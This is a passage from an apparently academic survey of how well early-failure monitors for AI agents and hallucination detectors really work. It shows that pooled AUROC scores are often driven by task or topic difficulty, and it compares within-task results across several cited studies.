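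An oracle with access to past outcomes has an advantage over a monitor that meets a new task. When the researchers used only the text of the software issue and the identity of the code repository, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Better task descriptions help. Each LiveClawBench task has a domain label and one of three difficulty levels, and a predictor using only these labels reached 0.826. Using only the identity of the model, out of 17, gave 0.568, and combining it with the task labels gave 0.845, so most of the cross-stratum signal in that collection comes from the tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite a model by Ge and colleagues that predicts success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks with an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent starts work. A monitor that judges difficulty well could therefore reach the mid-0.80s on new tasks without detecting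 anything about the run, but it's less clear that it could reach 0.94.

The highest published figure in their survey is 0.941, which Cho and colleagues obtained on the telecom tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool-using agents in customer service. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tried the difficulty oracle on tau2-bench, across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration. It scored between 0.752 and 0.901, with a median of 0.855. The oracle estimated each task's difficulty from about three other attempts, so its estimates were noisy. When they instead used each task's failure rate from the complete table of outcomes, including the outcome of the run being scored, the range rose to between 0.927 and 0.975. Difficulty could therefore account for the whole 0.941, but only if the predictor estimated it very accurately.

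### The first turns of a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained their own predictors on the opening turns of each run. The inputs included message length, error words, repeated actions, tool variety and the text itself. No task appeared in both the training and test data, and they computed both AUROCs from the same predictions.

| Information available | Collection | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
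|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Issue text and repository, nothing from the run | SWE-agent | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | SWE-agent | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | SWE-agent | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns | SWE-rebench | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
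| Opening turns | LiveClawBench | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

The pooled column is a poor guide to the within-task column. The LiveClawBench predictors have higher pooled figures than the ten-turn SWE-agent predictor, yet they are worse at telling a failed run from a successful one on the same task. On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stays at chance through turn 20, and every confidence interval includes 0.5. A difference in inputs doesn't seem to explain the contrast with SWE-agent, because rerunning the SWE-agent analysis with the eight features used for SWE-rebench changed the within-task figures by at most 0.035.

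LiveClawBench also allows a direct test of how much a run adds to the model's record on the same task. The failure rate on the model's other attempts gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Features from the complete current run gave 0.726 pooled and 0.587 within tasks. Combining them with the failure rate gave a pooled AUROC of 0.923, a gain of 0.029 over the failure rate alone. The gain was almost entirely in the ranking of runs, since the Brier score, a measure of the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, did not improve.

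### Activations and a length baseline

A model's activations might contain signs of failure that don't show in its behavior. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut the Laguna and Qwen3.6 runs after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and fed the tokens back through the models. They then trained linear probes on the last token's activation at four depths in the network.

The within-task AUROC averaged 0.513 on the Laguna runs and 0.509 on the Qwen3.6 runs. Only one combination of turn and depth, with an AUROC of 0.551 on the Qwen3.6 runs, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The probes could detect a signal where one existed. They scored 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, and other probes identified the code repository from the activations almost perfectly.

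On the Laguna runs, a much simpler baseline that used only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns beat the best activation probe at every checkpoint, by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC. Its within-task AUROC, however, was 0.502 to 0.503. After a fixed number of turns, the token count presumably depends mostly on the length of the issue and of the files the agent opened, so it helps identify the task but carries almost no information about how the run is going.

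*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about activations. It describes a series of probes that abort an agent's run when they predict failure, with thresholds that limit how many successful runs are lost. In its tests, monitors that used only behavior were consistently weaker, and adding behavioral features to the activation probe didn't help. The two results are compatible. After one turn, an agent has hardly done anything, but its activations already encode the task description in detail, so a probe on its activations could beat a behavioral monitor even if it detected only task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues are inclined to interpret such findings this way. A within-task comparison on the same runs would show whether they are right.

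### Two published monitors, tested again

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested both their own predictors and monitors designed by other researchers, because poor results from their own predictors alone might only show that those predictors were poor.

The first was Cho and colleagues' method, which turns each run into a sequence of action types and measures the transitions between them. The original code was not available, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. On complete SWE-agent runs, their version had a pooled AUROC of 0.806, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

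They also found a leak in how the original work measured early prediction. Cho and colleagues set their checkpoints at percentages of the finished run, and report that features from the first half of a SWE-agent run achieve 92% of the AUROC of the whole. But nobody watching a run in progress knows when it has reached 25% or 50%. These checkpoints make it possible to calculate the final length from the number of turns in the excerpt. If the first quarter has ten turns, the run lasts about 40, and long runs fail more often. At the 25% checkpoint, the rebuilt method scored 0.630. At a fixed turn count that gave it a similar amount of the run, it scored 0.566, and final length by itself scored 0.614. About half of the apparent early signal, measured as the margin over 0.5, therefore came from information that would not be available during the run.

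Cho and colleagues consider length as an explanation for their results on complete runs. On SWE-agent, they report an AUROC of 0.659 for length alone and 0.790 for the structure of the actions, so length can't fully explain the results there. They also acknowledge a weakness in their stopping rule, which flags SWE-agent runs on average 32% of the way through, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.904. Flagging every run would score 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs in their data fail.

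The other monitor, from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make benchmarks cheaper. Testing one frontier model on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $700 to $900, and developers repeat the test many times. EarlyEval uses two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, and stops a run when either one's confidence is high enough. It then records the predicted outcome as the score. The classifiers are trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. Their inputs include the agent's behavior, the task description, and details of the reference solution, such as its size and how much of it the agent has reproduced. On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues report that EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs with 95% accuracy, which saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average.

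When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran EarlyEval's released features on SWE-rebench tasks that were absent from the training data, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. The within-task AUROC at that point was exactly 0.500. It was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when the pooled AUROC had reached 0.77. Results on SWE-agent were a little better, at 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

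The re-test's result doesn't refute Shi and colleagues. A benchmark score is a total over tasks, so knowing that nearly every agent fails a certain task is a legitimate reason to stop early and record a failure. The re-test also used a single model's runs on unfamiliar tasks, a harder setting than the one EarlyEval was built for. But the result is evidence against using the same classifiers to decide whether an agent working on a new problem should continue.

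### Later turns, weaker agents and same-task training

The within-task signal on SWE-agent grows as a run goes on. Part of that growth could be an artifact, because fewer than half of the runs last 20 turns and those that do may be easier to judge. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked this by following only the 63,657 runs that last at least ten turns. In this group, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. On the runs from the *Latent Programming Horizons* project, behavioral features stayed near chance in the early turns and reached 0.656 on complete runs.

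Failures are also easier to recognize in weaker agents. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC falls as the model's capability rises (a rank correlation of −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These individual values are rough, since the 1,000 same-task pairs amount to only about 60 per model. But the much larger SWE-agent dataset shows the same pattern. After ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. The researchers treat this as an association, since the models differ in more than capability. If it holds up, monitors that work on today's weaker agents may work less well on stronger future ones.

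The strongest case for early stopping comes from Wang and colleagues, who controlled for task difficulty when training their monitor. The monitor learns from each run's final outcome, and it also learns to give different scores to successful and failed runs of the same task at a similar stage of progress. In addition, it learns to estimate, at each point in a run, how many of the tests the agent is supposed to fix would pass. Runs last at most 100 steps, and the monitor raises no alarms in the first 20.

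With a target of losing 5% of successful runs, this monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs by the agent it was trained on and saved 20.4% of the tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%, so the monitor detects something beyond run length. These results pool alarms across all 100 test tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much of the monitor's performance comes from separating failing from successful runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor's input, and the results give mixed evidence. At a 15% target, leaving out the recent steps cut the share of failures caught from 58.1% to 44.9%, which they take as confirmation that the monitor depends on the agent's behavior. Yet 44.9% is a lot for a monitor whose only remaining text input is the problem description. For a smaller agent at the 5% target, leaving out the recent steps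 made almost no difference (39.8% against 39.0%).

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained a predictor directly on same-task pairs. Its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five, slightly better than ordinary training but still weak. They suggest that Wang and colleagues succeed largely by waiting, which is plausible. The two sets of results don't conflict, since nearly all of the null results concern the first ten turns and Wang and colleagues ignore the first 20.

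### First tokens of a mathematical solution

Bulut found the same problem in research on models that reason at length about mathematics. In one of these studies, Joey David (2025) used activations from the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. The study used only one attempt per problem.

Bulut first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct. In a public collection of 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score depended only on whether that attempt was right. This crude proxy for difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, inside the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of activations report. On 64 graduate-level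 science questions, each with 256 attempts by another model, the same method had an AUROC of 0.917.

Bulut next rebuilt the four-token probe on data with many attempts per problem, using a public set of 128 problems with 256 solutions each by a 7-billion-parameter model. To obtain the activations, Bulut fed the solutions back through a compressed copy of that model. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 (95% confidence interval 0.735 to 0.919), which matches the published result. The within-problem comparison used the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, which contain 94% of all failures. On these, the same probe scored 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527), and it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, from token 4 to token 512.

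The pooled figure also fell quickly, from 0.678 at token 8 to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. A probe that detected how an attempt was going should instead improve as the attempt unfolds. Bulut attributes the drop to traces of the problem statement in the first few activations, which fade as the model writes.

In a separate experiment, Bulut tested whether early signals add anything to a question-only baseline, using two small models and an analysis fixed in advance and run once on held-out problems. Adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens changed the AUROC for eventual success from 0.828 to 0.853. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result doesn't establish a gain, but a fairly large one remains possible. The test included only 33 runs, and for one of the two models the baseline was already perfect and couldn't improve.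 The within-problem result on the 22 problems is much stronger evidence.

After reporting the planned results, Bulut looked for within-problem signals that the original probe might have missed. A new probe, trained on activations with each problem's average subtracted, was at chance at token 4 but reached an AUROC of 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) at token 32. Separate probes for each problem found that the early signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of the three, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than correct ones because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. Skipping the work is a real sign of failure and is visible from the first tokens, but the three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

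### Certainty across a whole response

Developers often use a model's certainty about each token as an easily computed sign that its answer is right. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 258 questions from mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science exam, collecting 512 responses from each model to each question. One of its four measures, the logit gap, is the difference between the highest and twentieth-highest scores the model gives to possible next tokens, averaged over all positions in the response.

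A correct response had a larger logit gap than an incorrect response to a different question 80.1% of the time, but only 58.3% of the time when both responses were to the same question. About 99% of pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which obscured the weaker same-question result. Certainty distinguished correct from incorrect responses better across questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, data set and measure. For one model, Gemma 4 26B, the same-question figure was 0.498, so its logit gap was no better than chance for choosing between two answers to a question.

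Some of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which the within-question measure leaves out. Zhou and colleagues examined this with a related measure, the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate also has the higher average certainty. It was 0.740 on all questions but 0.666 on those with mixed outcomes. On the mixed-outcome questions, the within-question AUROC, with each question weighted equally, was 0.615. The confidence interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 just includes zero.

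The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Over the first 1,000 tokens, certainty had a within-question AUROC of 0.500, but it ranked questions by success rate almost as well (0.723) as certainty over the whole response did. Over the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.626. Signs of failure also emerged late in the agent data. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to set how many responses to sample and late certainty to weight each response's vote. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% and used 82% fewer tokens, with the savings coming from early certainty.

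### Tasks that drop out of the comparison

Only between a fifth and two-fifths of the strata in the agent data have mixed outcomes, and the within-task AUROC leaves out the rest. Detecting that an agent is stuck in a loop on a task it never solves therefore does not improve a monitor's score, although stopping that run would save money.

The choice of weights can also affect the result. Counting every pair equally gives less influence to tasks where failures are rare, and Bulut found the clearest early signs in those tasks. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, the logit gap's same-question figure is 0.583 when pairs are weighted equally and 0.615 when questions are, so certainty appears to work somewhat better on questions where most attempts have the same outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that other weightings barely changed their early results.

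A within-task AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that there is no signal. The probe study on the Laguna runs had about an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true AUROC was 0.554, but it could easily have missed one of 0.53. The researchers also excluded runs of more than 16,000 tokens because of memory limits, which reduced the number of usable tasks from 203 to 142. Errors in the outcome labels would also pull the AUROC toward 0.5, although the researchers estimate that such errors are too rare to hide an AUROC of 0.6 or more.

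There may also be nothing to detect early on. If the outcome depends on a choice the agent makes at turn 40, no monitor can predict it at turn 5. Bulut has some evidence that outcomes stay undecided for a long time. In one experiment, small models continued from partial solutions to mathematical problems. Bulut took 148 cases in which some of the first four continuations had succeeded and others had failed, and ran four more continuations of each. In 55 cases, three to five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

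## Audits of hallucination benchmarks for topic and source effects

Most hallucination benchmarks contain only one answer per question from each model, so researchers can't compare a model's failures and successes on the same question the way the studies of repeated attempts did. They can still check how much of a published score depends on the mix of examples. Some run a simple baseline on the same data and see how close its score comes to the detector's. Others split the data by task, topic or source and compute an AUROC for each part, or rebuild the data without a suspected shortcut and test the detector again.

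### Task type in RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a collection of 17,790 answers that six language models wrote from documents supplied in the prompt. Human annotators marked the statements that the documents do not support. The prompts ask for an answer to a question about web passages, a summary of a news article, or a description of a business based on structured JSON data. The paper that introduced the collection, *RAGTruth* (2024), includes an analysis by task type, but several later research groups reported a single figure for all three tasks.

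Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, looked into one such figure. It belonged to ReDeEP, the leading detector on this data at the time, which measures how much attention a model pays to the supplied documents and how strongly its stored knowledge alters the output. They computed its AUROC separately for each task:

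| Model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 |

For every model, the pooled figure is higher than any of the three task figures. The cause is a spurious correlation between task type and the hallucination label. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% in question answering and 46% in summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's 0.732. The task is also easy to recognize from the model's activations, since a linear classifier trained on them picked out the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0.

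The published precision figures imply that the LLaMA-2 7B test set has 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 data-to-text answers, 52 question-answering answers and 51 summaries. These counts reproduce the 0.712 exactly. With these counts, about 27% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one non-hallucinated answer come from the same task. If all four ReDeEP figures were computed from the same scores, ReDeEP's AUROC is about 0.55 on same-task pairs and 0.80 on cross-task pairs. The rule that uses only the task has AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.79.

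Some detectors did better within tasks. A linear probe on the activations scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on the three tasks and 0.795 overall, so RAGTruth answers seem to carry some signal beyond the task. Two other classifiers, a random forest and one based on features from a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations into simpler components), beat ReDeEP on all three tasks but scored below it overall. This looks like a Simpson-type reversal in published data, but the evidence is imperfect because the per-task figures can come from different settings for each task. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained on single tasks with the settings that had worked best overall, neither classifier beat ReDeEP on all three.

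Even the within-task signal may be specific to the data. Detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. The researchers do not blame RAGTruth, which reported its results by task. They recommend doing the same and comparing every detector with a naive rule based on features of the data set.

### Predicting errors from the question

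RAGTruth has an obvious grouping, but many benchmarks don't. Questions can differ in topic, form and obscurity all at once, and nobody may have labelled these properties. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, propose a baseline that needs no labels of this kind. They call its score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and compute it as follows:

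1. Ask the language model (here LLaMA-3 8B) every question and record whether each answer is right.
2. Convert each question into a vector with a separate, much smaller text encoder of 22.7 million parameters.
3. Train a classifier to predict from these vectors whether the large model's answer is right.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on held-out questions. This is the AQE.

The small encoder can represent a question's topic and form, but the researchers assume it holds too little knowledge to tell whether the large model knows the answer. They then train a probe on the large model's activations and subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC to estimate the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

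The probe uses activations from just before the model writes its answer, so it would give every attempt at a question the same score. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of information about the question: what an outsider could infer from its wording, and what depends on the particular model's memory.

On six data sets, the AQE ranged from 0.667 to 0.826. The highest value was for ParaRel, a set of factual questions that LLaMA-3 8B gets nearly all right in some domains and nearly all wrong in others. The form of the question also affects the AQE, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. Incomplete answer keys contribute too. If the key for Daniel Bernoulli's field lists only physics, a correct answer of "mathematics" counts as a hallucination, and the classifier can learn which topics have this problem.

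To reduce these effects, Seo and colleagues removed two-option questions from some data sets and, in others, arranged the training and test data so that they shared no domains. Both scores fell:

| Data set | Change | AQE before | AQE after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | No shared domains | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | No two-option questions | about 0.70 | 0.554 | 0.806 | 0.732 |
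| Mintaka | Both | 0.667 | 0.616 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| Explain | No shared domains | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.847 | 0.686 |

On ParaRel, the probe's margin over the AQE grew from 0.06 to 0.13, even though the probe's own score fell. On Explain, which asks for long answers, the margin shrank from 0.15 to 0.07. A much simpler detector, which asks the model to answer in one word and uses the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, did better on ParaRel. Its AUROC was 0.692 before the change and 0.731 after, which is higher than the probe's. A confidence score of this kind can encode little about the topic, so its AUROC depended less on the topic.

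The subtraction is hard to interpret because AUROCs are not additive. In the earlier two-group example, the group alone scored 0.90 and the best combination of group and score reached 0.954. Subtracting would credit the score with only 0.054, although it ranks a failure above a success 80% of the time within each group. A detector with considerable skill can therefore add only a small margin to a strong baseline. The "after" columns are hard to interpret for a different reason. Testing on new domains removes the domain shortcut, but it also tests the probe on unfamiliar material, which may cause some of the fall from 0.888 to 0.703.

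### PARALLAX and the text of the answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) carried out a much larger audit in *PARALLAX*, testing 22 detection methods on six test sets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. Their main concern is how benchmark builders present the answers. In four of the test sets, which they call teacher-forced, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and the model only reads them. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the answers were freely generated and labelled afterwards.

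The TxtEmb baseline uses only the wording of the answers. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, with rare words counting for more, and computes the cosine similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer. The formula gives one number per pair of answers, so to rank single answers the baseline presumably compares each one with the reference. If so, it uses reference answers that no detector has. It is also not a blind baseline, since its input includes the answers.

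For results above 0.85, the researchers describe three checks:

- They resample the test set 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval, whose lower end must be above 0.80.
- They shuffle the labels 30 times and confirm that the average AUROC falls to about 0.5.
- They subtract the TxtEmb score on the same test set, and the difference must be more than 0.05.

Only the last check addresses shortcuts. A detector that relied entirely on a formatting error in the benchmark would easily pass the other two, as did contrastive activation addition (CAA), which had an AUROC of 1.00 on two teacher-forced sets. CAA compares an answer's activations with the average difference between correct and hallucinated answers. The table also includes two supervised probes. SAPLMA uses a single layer of the network, and DRIFT, the researchers' own method, uses the differences between four upper layers.

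| Test set | Answers | TxtEmb | CAA | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal | Supplied | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | Supplied | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | Generated | 0.77 | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Generated | – | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu judge eight high scores. They reject three as artifacts, all on HaluEval or MedHallu, and call two others partial. They validate three, all on HaluBench: DRIFT at 0.915, a method based on activations before and after the answer at 0.966, and an ensemble that includes both at 0.956. The DRIFT result is the easiest to accept, because they say elsewhere that the before-and-after method needs supplied answers, which HaluBench is not meant to have. They don't list a verdict for SAPLMA, though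 its 0.911 is also well above the baseline.

The verdicts need some caution because three of the eight scores differ from the main results. On MedHallu, DRIFT scores 0.89 among the verdicts but 0.55 in the main results. On HaluEval, a method trained on deliberately corrupted answers scores 0.97 and 0.54 respectively, while DRIFT differs less, at 0.91 and 0.96. The clearest evidence of an artifact comes from a separate test, in which DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. The supplied text might not explain the whole drop, because the errors in freely written answers may also be subtler than the invented ones.

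HaluBench is also open to question. The main results give TxtEmb an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the teacher-forced sets, but a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50. HaluBench also covers several domains, and the 0.915 is pooled over all of them, so it could hide the same kind of effect that Dubanowska and colleagues found in RAGTruth. Reporting an AUROC for each domain would help settle this.

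Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Their table has two exceptions, at 0.39 and 0.78, but most methods are near chance. This seems to conflict with the 0.75 that Dubanowska and colleagues measured for SAPLMA on all RAGTruth tasks together. One possible explanation is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 answers that they describe as news and question answering. Excluding the data-to-text task would remove most of the difference in hallucination rates between tasks, and SAPLMA scored only 0.55 to 0.60 within single tasks.

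The table also shows the main limit of baseline audits, which is that a strong baseline proves that a shortcut exists but not that a detector uses it. On HaluEval, TxtEmb scores 0.98, yet SAPLMA and several other detectors are near chance. On the legal questions, TxtEmb scores 0.89 and both probes score about 0.50. These detectors fail for some other reason, so a warning about the shortcut doesn't apply to them.

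A detector can have the same AUROC as the baseline and rank the answers differently, because two scores can each reach 0.73 by getting different pairs right. The case against ReDeEP is strong because its AUROC falls when the task is held fixed. The naive rule's similar score would have been much weaker evidence by itself. A benchmark may still contain shortcuts when the baseline scores low, since a word-matching formula would miss any shortcut that depends on something other than matching words.

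### Detectors that fall when domains are mixed

Mixing domains can also make a working detector look useless. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three statistics that summarize the shape of a model's internal activity:

- The hidden score measures the volume spanned by the activation vectors of the tokens in a text.
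- Matrix entropy measures how evenly those vectors spread over different directions.
- The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

The researchers built questions with numerical answers in three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting how often a word appears. They made wrong answers by adding a number to the right one, and had Llama 3.1 8B read the results. For the largest errors, the AUROCs were:

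| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The attention score works to some degree in every domain, but its pooled AUROC is lower than the AUROC in any of the three. The typical value of each statistic varies more between domains than between right and wrong answers. Because the researchers created the errors themselves, an answer's domain is presumably a poor guide to whether it is right. In theory, pooling pulls an AUROC toward 0.5 under these conditions. Part of the drop, however, comes from the choice of layer. Each AUROC is the best over all layers of the network, and the best layer was near the end for multiplication but around the middle for history and counting. The pooled AUROC must use the same layer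 for all three domains.

To correct for the shift, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered versions of itself. They change the stated number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and compute the statistic for all six versions. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those six values, the normalized score is

normalized score = (original value − μ) / σ

In any domain, a correct answer should have a lower value than its altered neighbours, while a wrong answer should have a value similar to theirs. For the smallest errors, normalization raised the pooled AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

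This gain is too large to come only from lining up the domains. Adding a constant to all scores in a domain leaves the AUROC within it unchanged. For the smallest errors, the hidden score's AUROC was only 0.88 in multiplication, 0.66 in history and 0.51 in counting, so constants alone could hardly produce a pooled 0.96. The normalization also removes differences between questions in the same domain, because each question supplies its own reference values. In effect, the detector now tests whether the model treats the stated number differently from nearby numbers. This new test is better, but it needs six more passes through the model and a way to find and alter the answer, which is simple for a number in a fixed template but harder for a paragraph of prose.

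### Repeated errors and varying errors

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) group hallucinations by how consistently a model repeats them, rather than by features of the questions, as these audits do. They sample three answers to each question and count the question as a hallucination if none contains the correct answer. They call it a Ghost hallucination if at least two of the three answers agree, and Flickering otherwise. For example, one model answered baseball all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays (the correct answer is football), but gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed *The Mission*.

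Detectors based on disagreement between samples should miss Ghosts, a limitation Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge for semantic entropy. Across four models and three sets of factual questions, the AUC for telling hallucinations from correct answers by disagreement was 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering hallucinations. Where the AUC was below 0.5, the model was more consistent in its repeated errors than in its correct answers.

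The researchers point out that this contrast is partly circular, because agreement both defines the two groups and supplies the score. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other scores. The AUC was still 0.13 to 0.29 higher for Flickering hallucinations with a measure of how much the wording varies across whole responses, and 0.08 to 0.26 higher with a measure of meaning. The difference was positive in all 12 combinations of model and data set.

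A stricter test used LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked text over many steps. The detector used only the steps within each response and did not compare samples. Ghosts were detectable, but harder to detect than Flickering hallucinations. The AUC rose to between 0.60 and 0.79 for Ghosts, and was between 0.64 and 0.89 for Flickering hallucinations. The gap between the two types was statistically significant on all three data sets for LLaDA but on only one for Dream.

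All hallucinations in this study face the same set of correct answers, so the aggregate AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by how common each group is. The mix varies greatly between models. Ghosts make up 65% to 77% of LLaDA's hallucinations but only 16% to 30% of Dream's. Applying the weights to the disagreement score gives the last column here:

| Questions | Model | Ghost share | Ghost AUC | Flickering AUC | Aggregate AUC |
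|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | LLaDA | 69.9% | 0.479 | 0.900 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA | Dream | 28.5% | 0.340 | 0.796 | 0.67 |
| PopQA | LLaDA | 65.1% | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.66 |
| PopQA | Dream | 16.4% | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.74 |

On both data sets, the detector works better on LLaDA than on Dream for Ghosts and for Flickering hallucinations, yet its aggregate is higher on Dream. If Dream had LLaDA's share of Ghosts, the aggregates for Dream would be about 0.48 and 0.57 on the two data sets. Such a reversal is impossible when two detectors face the same failures, but here one detector faces the failures of two different models.

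The sizes of the groups are less certain than the difference between them. The figures for Dream come from 200 questions per data set, and its PopQA results include only about 20 Ghosts. Under a stricter definition of agreement, in which a second model must judge that each answer implies the other, LLaDA's share of Ghosts dropped to between 20% and 44%, though Dream's remained lower on every data set.

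### Rankings that depend on the calculation

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, report that the ranking of detectors changes on identical data. They test models that accept text, images, audio and video together on a benchmark with four parts: audio questions, visual questions, and two sets that combine sound and vision, one multiple-choice and one open-ended. Accuracy ranges from roughly 40% on the open-ended questions to over 80% on the visual ones.

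Their detectors give higher scores to answers that are more likely to be right. Semantic volume measures the spread of six sampled answers. Average grounding measures how closely the steps of the model's reasoning match the images and sounds in the question. In self-probing, the model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. The chain score comes from a classifier based on grounding and the coherence of the reasoning.

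| Answers from | Detector | Audio | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Visual | Average of parts | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Semantic volume | 0.667 | 0.542 | 0.592 | 0.606 | 0.602 | 0.637 |
| Gemini | Average grounding | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| MiniCPM | Self-probing | 0.694 | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.705 | 0.656 | 0.698 |
| MiniCPM | Chain score | 0.737 | 0.551 | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.660 | 0.650 |

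For each model, the detector with the lower average has the higher pooled AUROC. Ghinassi and colleagues attribute this to scores that happen to follow the difficulty of the four parts; self-probing, for instance, tends to give higher confidence on the parts where the model succeeds more often. They therefore use the average as their main result.

These are not Simpson-type reversals, because neither detector in either pair wins on all four parts. The averages also differ by only 0.008 and 0.004. The average has its own arbitrary weights, since the 200 open-ended test questions count as much as the 1,184 visual ones. The per-part figures are more useful than either summary. For screening Gemini's answers about audio, for example, semantic volume is the better choice, because average grounding does slightly worse than chance there.

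The same researchers also used a stricter test of whether a new detector adds anything to an existing one. Their existing detector was self-consistency, the share of the six sampled answers that agree with the most common one. They compared only questions with equal shares, so self-consistency had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On Gemini's visual answers, the AUROC of average grounding then fell from 0.732 to 0.575, so most of its apparent skill overlapped with that of self-consistency. On the audio answers, semantic volume kept an AUROC of 0.756. Hussain and Kantarcioglu could learn more from a similar comparison among answers with similar TxtEmb scores than from a gap of 0.05 between two AUROCs.

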